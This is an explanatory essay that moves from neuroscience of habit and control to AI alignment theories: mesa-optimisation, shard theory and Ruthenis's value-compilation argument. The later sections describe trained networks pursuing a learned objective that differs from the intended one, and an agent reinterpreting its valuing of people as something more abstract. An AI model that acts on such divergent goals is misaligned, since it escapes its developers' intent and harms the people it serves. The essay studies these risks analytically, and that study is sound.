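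*Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) describes three patients whose injuries included the front of the frontal lobes. They scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, but had severe difficulty dividing 15 to 30 minutes among several simple, open-ended tasks, and typically spent too long on one. Shallice and Burgess ruled out problems of memory and motivation. They concluded that the patients could form an intention but could not revive it later unless something in the situation prompted them.

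After such an injury, Papineau would still carry out his plan to post a letter at the next post box, because seeing the box would remind him. He might not carry out a plan to stop reading at eleven and leave for the barber unless he set an alarm. The control claim requires that people can both reason well about a problem and use that reasoning to guide what they do over the next half-hour. Three patients are a small sample, but they show that a person can do the first and still fail at the second.

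Damage to different parts of the frontal lobes also seems to cause different faults. *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* describes patients who find the right card-sorting rule and then lose it, which is common after damage low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Patients with damage to the upper outer part of the right frontal lobe tend to keep using a rule after it has stopped working. If both faults are in the supervisor, it has several parts that can fail separately.

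### The little man in the frontal lobes

Many psychologists suspected that the supervisor was a homunculus. *Person, Population, Mechanism* argues that deciding and reasoning are things people do, so explaining them with an inner mechanism modelled on a person leads to an endless series of inner persons. *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited* (2026) makes the same objection to theories of movement in which an inner "planner" computes the best path for a limb.

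The homunculus objection does not apply to every inner planner, only to those whose workings nobody can explain. STRIPS was an inner planner, but its programmers had written down every step it took. The objection did apply to the supervisor that Norman and Shallice proposed in 1980. They explained when it intervened and what it acted on, but not how it determined which schema needed more activation.

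Researchers have divided the supervisor into task switching, working-memory updating and response inhibition. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* argues that these names describe jobs without explaining how anything does them. In its more mechanical account of choice, a person sees crisps and a carrot, evidence for eating each builds up, and the first total to reach its threshold determines the action. Like contention scheduling, this explains how one action wins. A person on a diet also needs something that favours the carrot, and the paper attributes this bias to rules held in memory and to advance preparation.

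### When a reward loses its value

Experiments on animals made the question more precise by describing two mechanisms and a test to tell them apart. *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference* (Solway and Botvinick, 2012) defines a goal-directed decision as one based on predictions of an action's result and how much that result is worth. A *habit* is a direct link from a situation to a response, formed by past reward.

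The *outcome devaluation* test separates them in three steps:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after eating.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing now produces nothing, so it can't learn anything new from the results.

A rat that uses what it knows about the food will press less, while one acting from habit will keep pressing even though it would refuse the food. The sucrose experiment was the same kind of test, but it used thirst to change how much each reward was worth.

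In 1982, the psychologist Christopher Adams reported that rats with longer training kept pressing a lever for food even after the food had made them ill. Rats that had earned about 100 rewards in training pressed less than rats the food had not made ill, while rats that had earned about 500 pressed just as much. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) reports that many later studies replicated the effect.

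More recent experiments suggest that the amount of training is only one cause of insensitivity to devaluation. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021), only briefly trained mice pressed the lever for the devalued reward less, as Adams would have predicted. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), the appearance of the lever marked the start of each trial. The 13 rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but became insensitive within six. By contrast, the rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022) were still sensitive, as a group, after at least 100 sessions of working for alcohol, although some became more habitual and others less so.

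Dickinson has suggested that habits form because a rat that presses a lever constantly no longer finds out what happens when it doesn't press, so it loses track of the fact that pressing causes the food. If so, a training schedule that keeps the connection obvious should delay habits, however many times the rat presses.

The effect has proved hard to reproduce in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that volunteers trained for one day to press buttons for snacks pressed less for a snack after just eating their fill of it, while volunteers trained for three days did not. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts to produce habits by extra training, two of which tried to repeat Tricomi's experiment. Four laboratories tried again together and reported in 2022 that the amount of training had no overall effect.

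These failures don't show that people lack habits. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had volunteers practise pressing a particular key for each symbol, then changed the keys for some symbols. People who had practised for days pressed the old keys when they had very little time to prepare, but not when they had longer. The habit was still present, but something slower overrode it. Volunteers in a devaluation test usually have time to think, and they may guess what the experimenter is looking for.

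Passing the devaluation test does not show that an animal has a planner either. If a desire for food triggers pressing, as Papineau suggests in his account of the sucrose experiment, a rat that loses the desire will stop. An older experiment is closer to the dead-branches test, in which an animal must use a fact that had no value when it learned it. Solway and Botvinick describe how Hugh Blodgett (1929) let rats explore a maze without food for several sessions. After the rats found food in the exit box, they immediately made far fewer wrong turns. They had evidently learned the layout before it was useful. However, this knowledge was spatial, as in other examples of planning in rats.

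### Control by the less uncertain system

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an explanation of the overtraining effect. Solway and Botvinick credit them with treating goal-directed choice as *model-based reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns how likely each action is to lead to each result and how much reward each result brings. It then calculates an action's value by searching through its likely consequences. The habit system instead stores a value for each action and adjusts it slightly after every try. Both systems estimate how uncertain their values are, and the system with the less uncertain values controls the action.

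The planning system learns faster, because it can combine everything it has experienced. But searching through consequences introduces errors of its own, which further training doesn't remove. The habit system learns slowly, but looking up a stored value adds no error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after *n* rewarded presses the uncertainty (variance) of each system's value for pressing is

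$$U_{\text{plan}} = \frac{1}{n} + 0.05 \qquad U_{\text{habit}} = \frac{10}{n}$$

| Rewarded presses | Planning system | Habit system | System in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.500 | Planning |
| 100 | 0.060 | 0.100 | Planning |
| 500 | 0.052 | 0.020 | Habit |

Control passes to the habit system after 180 presses. If pressing produces food nine times in ten and the food is worth 1, both systems value pressing at about 0.9. The rat then becomes ill after eating the food, so the food is now worth −1. The planning system lowers its value for pressing to −0.9, but the habit system's value stays at 0.9 until the rat presses and tastes the result. A rat with 100 rewarded presses will therefore stop, because the planning system still controls it, while one with 500 will continue.

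The proposal explains Adams's result and predicts that actions close to the food will stay goal-directed longer, because a short search introduces less error. The human failures are harder to interpret. Searching one step ahead may be so easy for people that their planning system never becomes the less certain one. That would make the failures consistent with the theory, but almost any result could be explained this way unless researchers measured the two uncertainties independently of the behaviour.

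*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* makes time the deciding factor instead. Planning is more accurate but slower, so an animal should plan only when the likely improvement in its choice is worth the delay. This is close to Papineau's view that people plan when the decision is important and they have time, and to the three-layer robots that acted while their planners worked. The model was meant to reproduce the effect of overtraining in simulations of a rat that presses a lever and then collects the food.

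Whichever quantity it compares, an arbiter between the planning and habit systems does not support the unity claim. If those two systems produce all of an animal's behaviour, and the arbiter always chooses between them, then one mechanism does affect everything the animal does. But that mechanism only compares two numbers. It has no goals and no information about levers or food. It may not even be a separate mechanism. Each system could activate its favoured action with a strength that increased with its certainty, and the animal would take the more strongly activated action.

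Comparing uncertainties also answers the objection that a controller needs its own basis for choosing between lower mechanisms, but the arbiter then depends on each system's estimate of its own reliability, which can be wrong. After 500 presses, the habit system in the example has very low uncertainty about the value of a food that now makes the rat ill.

Experiments on mice have located part of the brain's planning system in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) found that neurons there predicted which state an action would lead to and registered whether the prediction came true. Interfering with the region disrupted the updating of model-based strategies but left simple learning from reward intact. These results are good evidence that the two processes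 are separable, but they explain little about what chooses between them.

### One network for many kinds of problem

Brain imaging has provided some of the best evidence for a general mechanism. The neuroscientist John Duncan gave the name *multiple-demand network* to a set of frontal and parietal regions that become more active when a task gets harder, whether it involves words, numbers, shapes or sounds. In 2010, Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 patients with damage to various parts of the brain. Even after allowing for the total amount of damage, they found that patients with more damage within the network had lost more *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

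Scans alone can show only that a region is active during many tasks. The lesion results show that people need these regions to reason well, but not exactly what the regions contribute. A region the size of a coin could still contain many specialised mechanisms side by side.

Other lesion data are less specific. In *Strategy and suppression impairments after right lateral prefrontal and orbito-frontal lesions*, 25 patients with frontal damage solved a median of 7 abstract reasoning problems, compared with 10 for 28 healthy people. The patients also named fewer pictures, 19 compared with 24, so the loss was not confined to reasoning. The five patients with damage to the outer side of the right frontal lobe and the six with damage to the underside both had a median of 7 on the reasoning problems, but both groups were small.

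The network supports the generality claim fairly well. But a shared planner would produce the same pattern of activity as a central controller if experimenters always gave it difficult tasks. The three patients in Shallice and Burgess's study are again a warning, because they scored well on intelligence tests but could not organise their time.

### Choosing without a controller or a common scale

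In *Control without controllers* (2017), Benjamin Eisenreich, Rei Akaishi and Benjamin Hayden argued that a brain could regulate itself with no part devoted to control. Their models were animal groups, such as insect colonies, in which order comes from each member following simple rules. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), Hayden and Niv described how a swarm of bees chooses a new home. Possible sites differ in about twenty ways that matter. Each scout checks three or four of these, rather badly, and signals to the others how good the site seemed. Better sites attract more scouts, who attract others, until one site wins without any bee having compared the sites.

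The swarm decides without a central arbiter, and there is evidence that some decisions in the brain follow similar principles. But the swarm chooses among options that already exist, and the race between them, like the competition between Sperber's modules, could not combine separate facts into a new plan.

Hayden and Niv challenge the idea that the brain gives every option a value on one scale, a "common currency", and picks the highest. Many neuroscientists place this scale in the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes. Hayden and Niv point out that neurons there may respond weakly to a reward when the alternative is better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative is worse. Such neurons would signal a preference rather than a fixed value. A good test of a common scale would be to check whether two offers of 0.1 millilitres of juice produce the same activity as one offer of 0.2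 millilitres, but Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried it.

They also describe learning methods that don't need a value for each action. Suppose four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A system that strengthens whatever turns out better than expected may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It will then choose the third action, which earns as much juice as possible, but the strengths don't record that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

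Stefano Palminteri and colleagues found something similar in people in 2015. Their volunteers learned which of two options won money more often, and which of another two lost money less often. Later they tended to prefer the better losing option to the worse winning option, even though the winning option was worth more. Hayden and Niv take this as evidence that people had learned what to do without learning what the options were worth. People might instead have learned each option's value relative to the other option in its pair, which would produce the same mistake. Either explanation counts against the idea that people value options on one fixed scale across settings.

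Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, give the more everyday example of a university choosing between two job candidates. One has the stronger research record, with a citation score of 62 against 40, and the other has the better teaching rating, 7 out of 10 against 4. Walasek and Brown argue that no further scale exists to weigh 22 points of citation score against 3 points of teaching. The selectors can compare the candidates as researchers or as teachers, depending on their goals at the time.

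If people have only local scales and the situation determines which one they use, their trade-offs should often shift, which the unity claim rules out. Walasek and Brown concede that it is difficult to prove that no universal scale exists. Their case rests on how many puzzling choices are easier to explain without one. Hayden and Niv also concede that the brain can calculate values when it needs to.

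### Two prey and one joystick

*Neural basis of compositional control* (Chericoni, Fine and colleagues, 2026) brought several of these ideas together by studying choices that people revise as they move. Participants used a joystick to chase coloured squares that fled across a screen, and had 20 seconds to catch one. Each square's colour showed its speed and point value, and faster squares were worth more. Fifty healthy volunteers took part, along with 19 patients who already had electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy, which let the researchers record from single neurons.

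The researchers explain the players' movements as a mixture of two simple controllers, one for each prey. Each controller works out how to reduce the player's distance from its own prey and match that prey's velocity. A *meta-controller* sets a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and the movement is

$$u = w\,u_1 + (1-w)\,u_2$$

where *u*₁ is the movement that would best pursue the more valuable prey and *u*₂ the one that would best pursue the other. If the first calls for a push of 10 units to the right and the second for 10 units upwards, a weight of 0.7 produces 7 units to the right and 3 upwards.

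Chericoni and colleagues compared this mixture of controllers with two other models. In one, the player pursued a single prey at a time. In the other, one controller aimed at a blend of the two prey's positions. The mixture performed best, with an average probability of 84 per cent. Players spent 36 to 43 per cent of the time in a blended state, with a weight between 0.15 and 0.85.

Baylor College of Medicine's press release, *Beyond yes or no*, says that the brain continuously blends goals rather than simply switching between them. The paper also found plenty of switching. Players were committed to one prey more than half the time, and the researchers identified 6,366 complete switches from one prey to the other.

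The anterior cingulate cortex seemed to be most involved in these switches. Its largest group of switch-related neurons became steadily more active as a switch approached, and some of this increase remained after the researchers accounted for speed, distance and other features of the chase. Before a switch, they could predict its direction from activity in this region about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They could tell the direction from hippocampal activity only after the switch, though some neurons there gave an earlier, briefer sign that a switch was coming. They could never tell the direction from activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. Chericoni and colleagues conclude that the cingulate region acts as the meta-controller, the hippocampus keeps track of the current strategy, and the orbitofrontal cortex represents the value of the prey.

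Hayden is also a senior author of this paper, and its conclusions partly conflict with his earlier ones. Nine years after he argued that the brain might not need an explicit controller, the paper reports evidence for one. It also attributes a value signal to the orbitofrontal cortex. The conflict is only partial because a signal about the relative value of two prey need not be a common currency, and because the new controller, like Norman and Shallice's supervisor, adjusts simpler controllers without replacing them.

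The recordings can't show that the cingulate region causes the switches. Its activity would also rise before a switch if it were receiving an early signal of a decision made elsewhere, and the researchers think it almost certain that other areas, from which they did not record, have major roles. The behavioural result is uncertain too, because neither rival model included a planner that worked out one path to suit both prey. A player who steered between the two prey to keep both within reach might be following a single plan, but the analysis would classify it as a mixture.

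The game involved only two goals, both of them chases using the same joystick. Even if there is a meta-controller, it could therefore be a central controller or a mechanism that settles conflicts over where to move but plays no part in decisions such as choosing a barber. Researchers could test this by interrupting the chase with a different kind of decision, such as whether to stop and answer a question for money, and checking whether the same neurons became active before the player changed course.

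## Two accounts of what training puts inside an artificial agent, 2019–2022

A rat that presses a lever out of habit looks just like one that presses because it knows the lever delivers food, until somebody makes the food unattractive. Alignment researchers, who try to make artificial systems pursue what people intend, have the same problem with neural networks. Training scores what a network does and adjusts its parameters, often billions of numbers, so that it tends to score higher. Nobody writes the mechanism that produces the behaviour, and many different mechanisms could earn the same score.

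Between 2019 and 2022, researchers developed two accounts of what training might produce inside an artificial agent. In the first, training can produce a network that searches for actions that serve an objective of its own. In the second, training produces many separate influences that share a planner and are each active in certain situations.

### A network that searches

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word *optimiser* for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. The paper's opening example, a bottle cap, is not an optimiser because the designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle, while the cap itself does no searching.

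Gradient descent, the usual training method, is an optimiser in this sense because it searches for parameters that score well. If it finds a network that also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a *mesa-optimiser* (they use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta"). The training score is the *base objective*, and what the network's own search optimises for is the *mesa-objective*. Programmers can directly choose only the base objective.

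The two can differ without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent is trained in mazes where every door is red, and earns reward for reaching doors. It will do equally well in training whether it learns to seek doors or red things. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that learned to seek red things will skilfully find its way to the red objects instead of the doors.

A mesa-optimiser that searches for actions satisfies the existence claim by definition. It doesn't have to satisfy the generality claim, since a network that could only plan routes through mazes would count. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a mesa-optimiser is the whole network and not a smaller agent inside it, but their definition doesn't specify how much of the network's behaviour the search has to produce. They give no argument for the unity claim, which matters most for safety. They say in a footnote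 that they assume search is enough to make a system's objectives coherent, and that this assumption needs more work.

### Why training might produce one, and why it might not

Their main reason for expecting mesa-optimisers is that search copes well with variety. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. Suppose an agent will meet *N* situations, each of which requires a completely different policy, and training has *P* bits to spend. Building a network that can do *x* bits of searching for itself costs *f*(*x*) bits, and training divides the rest among the *N* situations. The total optimisation behind the agent's behaviour in any one situation is then

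$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

and training should favour the value of *x* that makes this total largest. With invented values of *P* = 10,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², the results are as follows.

| Situations (*N*) | Best amount of search (*x*) | Tuning per situation | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
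| 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 5 |

Search adds little when there are two situations, but with 2,000 it makes the total twenty times larger. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its result depends mostly on the assumption that the situations have nothing in common. People drive in unfamiliar towns largely with habits they learned in familiar ones. If a heuristic that helps in one situation also helps in a hundred others, training effort is spread less thinly.

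Another reason is compression. Training tends to favour simple networks, and a list of every turn in a long maze is longer than a method for solving any maze. A network trained on a single maze might therefore learn to solve any maze. But a short, general method need not involve search. For example, a person can get out of many mazes by keeping one hand on the wall, without comparing any routes.

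The third reason is that people plan, so a network that has to predict people may need some machinery for planning, which it could then use to choose its own actions. This has become more relevant since 2019 because language models learn largely by predicting what people have written.

Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why a network might learn heuristics rather than search. Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, need only a few rules. Developers were also spending far more computation on training a network than on running it, which favours working out good heuristics in advance, as would a penalty on running time. And if engineers build a search procedure into the system, as they did for the best chess and Go programs, the network has less need to learn one. Memory, however, favours search, because a network that can store intermediate results has longer to work. This consideration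 now counts for more, since many recent language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

Their most serious doubt is whether training could produce a search procedure at all. Gradient descent makes small changes, and each one generally has to improve the score. A partial search procedure may be useless, so training could fail to find a complete one even if a complete one would score best.

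Alex Turner, one of the two originators of shard theory, has similarly objected to inferring what training will produce from what would score well. The outcome also depends on whether a series of small changes can lead to it. A gunsmith who understood natural selection but knew no biology might overlook this and conclude that wolves will evolve sniper rifles, since armed wolves would outcompete the rest. Shard theory starts from the changes that reward makes to the agent.

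### How reward builds a shard

Turner and Quintin Pope published shard theory in September 2022. Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, whose summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Similar situations then tend to prompt similar thoughts.

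A *shard* is a computation that past reward has shaped and that affects decisions when the context activates it. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope compares reward to a chisel, because reward shapes what a system values but the system need not value reward. Shard theory is mainly about people, but David Udell's *Shard Theory* presents it as a research programme on reinforcement learners in general, both human and artificial.

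Pope and Turner's own example is a baby that learns to like juice:

1. The baby happens to drink some juice. The sugar triggers reward, which strengthens whatever the baby was doing just before, such as grabbing a pouch in front of it. So far this is only a reflex.
2. Meanwhile the baby learns to predict what it will see and feel. This gives it a world model, which it can build without any reward.
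3. One day the model represents a pouch behind the baby. The baby happens to turn round, sees the pouch, and the old reflex does the rest. Reward now strengthens turning round when the *model* places juice out of sight.
4. After many such episodes, the baby has learned rules such as "if this movement should bring the juice into view, make it". These rules are the beginnings of a planner. Reward strengthens them because they help the baby get juice and other things it likes.
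5. Once the planner exists, the juice-shard influences it by *bidding*, which means making the baby more likely to adopt plans that its world model predicts will lead to juice.

The juice-shard does no planning of its own. It may bring a memory of juice to mind at a good moment, but only because doing so has led to juice before. Pope and Turner guess that most shards optimise only about as much as a thermostat does.

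The result closely resembles the shared planner in the primate and apples example. Papineau thought that evolution had added a planner to older mechanisms, whereas here much of the planner's development happens within a single lifetime.

### The juice and the adult

Now suppose the baby is facing a friendly adult, with the pouch behind it. Attention from adults has been rewarding too, so the baby also has an adult-shard. Pope and Turner don't specify how the planner combines bids, but the simplest method would be to add them up. With invented numbers:

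| Plan | Juice-shard | Adult-shard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn round and drink | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Stay and play | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Fetch the juice and bring it to the adult | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The baby fetches the juice and brings it to the adult, although each shard favoured some other plan more. If the baby couldn't settle on one plan, it might turn back and forth between the juice and the adult and reach neither. Pope and Turner expect learning to discourage this.

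Suppose instead that a blanket covers the pouch. The baby is just as thirsty and knows just as well where the juice is, but the juice-shard responds to hidden juice at only a fifth of its usual strength. The totals are now 1, 4 and 3.8, so the baby stays and plays. Its trade-off between juice and company has changed although its needs and knowledge have not, which the unity claim rules out.

### Neither a fixed utility function nor a list of reflexes

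A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent with a fixed utility function picks the action with the highest expected utility. Pope thinks this describes people poorly, and gives the example of someone who hides the Oreos to avoid eating them. If the person had one fixed value for eating an Oreo and another for being fit, they could weigh the two, and hiding the Oreos would achieve nothing. Hiding them makes sense if the sight of an Oreo activates a shard that was inactive when the person made the plan.

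This is good evidence against a fixed utility function, but weaker evidence for shard theory. Carruthers's planner would also behave like this if seeing a biscuit strengthened the desire to eat it, whether or not past reward had created that desire.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asks whether shards might bargain with one another until the whole system behaved as if it had a single utility function. Pope says he used to think so. He now thinks working out the bargain would take far too much computation, because the system would have to predict every context it might meet and which shards each context would activate. Pope's argument against perfect coherence is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out an approximate bargain that would take little computation and make an agent much more consistent.

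Filan, a vegan, also offers himself as a counterexample, because a principle he accepts in the abstract governs what he orders from a menu. Pope answers that this is unusual, and suggests that people may learn a preference for symmetry among their beliefs, which can extend a moral principle from humans to animals. This is a large concession, because if learning can give one principle this much control in some people, how unified an agent becomes may depend on its training. Some versions of shard theory even predict that the more strategic shards will gradually take control.

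Pope has another objection to utility functions. Researchers can sometimes redescribe a neural network as a system that minimises a mathematical quantity called its *energy function*, with exactly the same outputs. Examining that function would reveal no more about the network's goals than examining its parameters. Hubinger and colleagues make much the same point about the bottle cap, which perfectly maximises a score of 1 for doing whatever it does and 0 for anything else. The two accounts therefore agree that finding an objective that fits the behaviour proves very little. The 2019 account also requires the network to use the objective to search.

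A bare list of reflexes is also a poor description, because reflexes alone could not connect separate facts. The juice-shard refers to juice as the baby's world model represents it, so once the baby can plan, the baby could crawl by a new route to a kitchen where it has seen juice. The context that activates a shard can also include the agent's own thoughts. Pope suggests that a shard might activate when somebody has a rude thought and steer the next thought towards politeness.

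### Criticisms of shard theory

Critics of shard theory object that almost any policy can be divided into fragments. A perfectly rational planner does different calculations in the kitchen and in the garden, and an observer could call each one a shard. Some critics think the theory merely renames the common assumption that a neural network is a collection of heuristics.

Defenders of shard theory reply that a shard is more than a fragment of a policy. Different shards should favour different things, and the history of reward should predict when each is active. If adults have always given a baby juice in the kitchen and never in the garden, the baby's juice-shard should be stronger in the kitchen. This example is hypothetical, but an experiment could refute a theory that makes such predictions. One critic who accepted that behaviour has many learned parts still doubted that people have anything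 as neat as a separate shard for juice or sweets.

This is harder to settle because "shard" has no formal definition. Pope and Turner define a shard as the contextually activated computations that result from similar past reinforcement events, but do not say how similar the events must be or where one computation ends and another begins. Turner has agreed that the theory needs more precision, but points out that an informal theory can still make predictions that turn out right or wrong. MATS's *Team Shard*, a call for applicants to a research training programme, still invites theory-minded people to help formalise it.

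One later proposal is to record how each round of reward changes a network's parameters, look for recurring patterns of change, and call each pattern a shard. Two researchers could then at least check whether they had found the same shard. The method could be difficult to carry out, though, because each record could be as large as the network.

The theory also does not fully explain how simple shards become sophisticated ones. An introductory entry, also titled *Shard Theory*, suggests that shards in large networks may be sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another. Critics ask how a rule like "if juice is near, grab it" becomes something that can negotiate. The juice example partly answers this by showing how a reflex could come to use a world model, but Turner has conceded that a substantial gap remains.

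Other critics think the theory underrates the structure of the human brain. Pope and Turner assume that the cortex starts out more or less random, and that genes supply a reward system and ways of learning but no complicated values. Yet twin studies suggest that many values and biases are partly heritable. People also adopt many aims because they heard about them from others, and they can deliberately turn their attention away from things that past reward has made tempting.

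Turner replies that a trait can be heritable without being built in. Mathematical ability runs in families, but our ancestors faced little selection pressure to evolve a mechanism for mathematics. Genes might instead affect how quickly certain brain areas learn, or how they are first connected. This reply preserves the claim that people learn their values, but it somewhat weakens another claim that shard theorists have made, that a learner's architecture matters relatively little, because learning speed and initial connections are part of the architecture.

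An artificial network does not inherit a taste for sugar, so the objection is weaker against shard theory's predictions about machines. However, much of the case for the theory rests on how well it describes people, so flaws in that description also weaken the case for applying it to machines.

Finally, some critics expect broad training to produce an agent that pursues reward itself. They argue that as tasks become more varied, fewer things will coincide with reward in all of them, so training should eliminate agents that pursue imperfect substitutes. Turner answers that many different aims will always fit the rewards an agent has received, and that agents often fail to maximise reward even during training, for example by dying in video games or missing tricks they never tried. He is right that selection for reward doesn't guarantee a desire for it, but the critics' argument still gives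 some reason to expect fewer narrow, local goals in an agent with very broad training.

### Observations that would separate the two accounts

Both accounts allow a trained agent to plan and to value several things, so evidence of either would not show which account is right. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-objective to contain several convenient substitutes for the base objective, much as people care about food and company but seldom about spreading their genes.

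A variation on the red doors would be more informative. Suppose that during training the agent usually recognised doors by colour in large rooms, where it saw them from a distance, and by shape in narrow corridors, where it saw them from close up. Researchers then test it with blue doors and red boxes in both settings. An agent with a single mesa-objective, such as reaching doors or reaching red things, should pursue the same target in both. Shard theory predicts that the agent will tend to approach red boxes in rooms and blue doors in corridors.

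If it did, the agent could still be described as having one complicated objective, "red things in rooms and doors in corridors". To test this, researchers could start it in a corridor with two passages into a room it already knows, one coming out near a blue door and the other near a red box. An agent with the complicated objective would take the passage to the box, because a red box in a room is already its target while it is in the corridor. A shard activated by the corridor would instead send the agent towards the door, and the agent might then turn back for the box on entering the room. A single objective would be hard to reconcile with that reversal, since the agent would have gained no new information.

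The opposite result would be less decisive. Thoughts can activate shards, so thinking about the room might activate the shard for red things while the agent is still in the corridor. Unless shard theorists specify in advance what activates each shard, their theory could fit either result.

Researchers could also test the two accounts by intervening inside the network. If a single search serves one objective, changing the network's representation of that objective should redirect its behaviour in every situation. If there are several shards, changing one should affect behaviour mainly in the contexts that activate it. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought methods for interpreting networks were too limited to identify a mesa-optimiser reliably. Turner and several collaborators later tried such interventions on a small network trained to find cheese in mazes.

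## Whether a general planner would take over the agent that contains it, 2022–2025

In shard theory, many separate influences on behaviour share one planner. But a planner that can reason about anything can also reason about the agent it belongs to. It might work out what all those influences are for and pursue that directly in every situation.

In *Value Formation*, Thane Ruthenis (2022) argues that a general planner would take over the agent that contains it. Ruthenis thinks shard theory is basically correct, but only about an early stage in an agent's development. If so, the unity claim could be false of an agent at first and become true of it later.

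### From many heuristics to one goal

The model starts with an agent that has a world model and a large collection of heuristics. Each heuristic looks at some part of the world model and recommends actions, and together they earn at least half of the possible reward. Training then adds a *general-purpose search*, a planner that accepts any goal. It takes the state of the world model and a list of target values, and returns the actions that should bring the world closest to those values:

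$$\text{heuristic}(\text{part of the world model}) \rightarrow \text{actions}$$

$$\text{search}(\text{world model},\ \text{target values}) \rightarrow \text{actions}$$

If the target is "hair short by noon", such a search might return Papineau's walk to Camden Town, but something other than the search has to supply that target.

Ruthenis argues that training could not simply aim the search at reward, even though reward seems the obvious choice. The agent may have no concept of whatever earns the reward, just as Stone Age people had no concept of genes. Even if it has the concept, its heuristics contain knowledge that its world model lacks.

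Suppose crunching noises at night in a strange forest alarm a camper. Past attacks produced this reaction, but the camper can't explain it. If a planner aimed at survival took over every decision, it would lack the information that the noises mattered, and the camper would do worse. Training favours changes that help immediately, so it would not produce this takeover.

In comments under the essay, Turner replied that heuristics reflect what earned reward in certain past situations, not what earns it in general. That is true, but it weakens the argument only slightly, because training scores the agent in much the same situations.

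Ruthenis therefore expects the heuristics to steer the search at first. They can set its goal, as when pain makes people think only about stopping the pain. They can interfere while it runs, as when fear makes people flinch away from certain plans. They can also override its answer, as when somebody staggers back from a sudden threat.

Turner thought this step hardly needed an argument, because the planner probably grows out of the heuristics. An agent that likes both juice and milk needs to learn how to pick up a cup only once, and machinery that several heuristics share could develop into a planner. Ruthenis agreed that this was plausible, and said the rest of the argument should hold wherever the search came from. Up to this point, both are describing the same shared planner.

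They disagree about what happens next. Ruthenis expects the search to study the heuristics by recording when each one activates and imagining how it would respond in other situations. From the camper's alarm it could infer a goal, "don't get ambushed". An explicit goal is more useful than a reflex because the camper can now pitch the tent away from a noisy waterfall, look out for movement in the grass or warn a child. The camper can also ignore the alarm in a forest without predators, which means the heuristic has lost some of its control.

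Turner asked why the planner should be in charge of working out what the heuristics are for, when more general shards could be directing the planner. He also could not see why the heuristics would lose control at all. This takeover seems to be the weakest step in the model, because the planner's search needs a target from outside, and that includes the target "find out what the heuristics are for, and pursue that."

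Ruthenis argues that training would push an agent to look for the common purpose behind its heuristics. No single heuristic is a good guide to reward, but all of them together are, so an agent that finds their common purpose will cope better in new conditions. An agent that had learned the norms of one society would have no need to look for a purpose behind them, but one that training kept moving between societies with different norms would have to work out what norms are for. This argument is reasonable, but it predicts a takeover only in agents with very varied training, not in every agent that has a planner.

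The last step is *value compilation*, in which the search combines the goals it has inferred. Suppose one heuristic keeps 3 litres of water in the camper's flask and another keeps 4 litres in a can by the tent. Together they keep the total at 7 litres, so the search infers that only the total matters and pursues only that from then on. It could now empty the flask into the can, because the total would stay the same. If the flask mattered for a reason the search missed, such as long walks away from camp, the camper would go thirsty.

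Ruthenis describes a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows. The man decides that he really values status, and would now swap both for yachts and champagne. An artificial agent that valued people might similarly decide that it valued them only as an example of something more abstract.

When two goals have nothing in common, the search keeps both and weights them by how strongly the original heuristics competed. If one goal always overrides the other, the search may break the weaker goal into parts and try again. For example, a smoker who also wants to be healthy might realize that they smoke to relax and feel cool, and take up an elegant fidget toy instead.

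The order in which a person forms an opinion and feels an urge also matters. Somebody who has only read about spiders may conclude "I like spiders", then move to a country full of them and discover a strong urge to run away. That person may settle on liking spiders from a distance, or suppress the fear. Somebody who felt the fear from the start would have reached a more lukewarm view.

Turner also objected to the definition of the search. If a person who wants ice cream in three hours looked for the actions most certain to produce it, they might spend all their money hiring friends to fetch it from different shops. Ruthenis replied that the problem given to the search includes how much time and effort is worth spending, and conceded that the notation was misleading. The objection therefore counts against treating planning as a search for the most certain actions, but the takeover argument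 doesn't depend on that view.

### What shifting goals would cost

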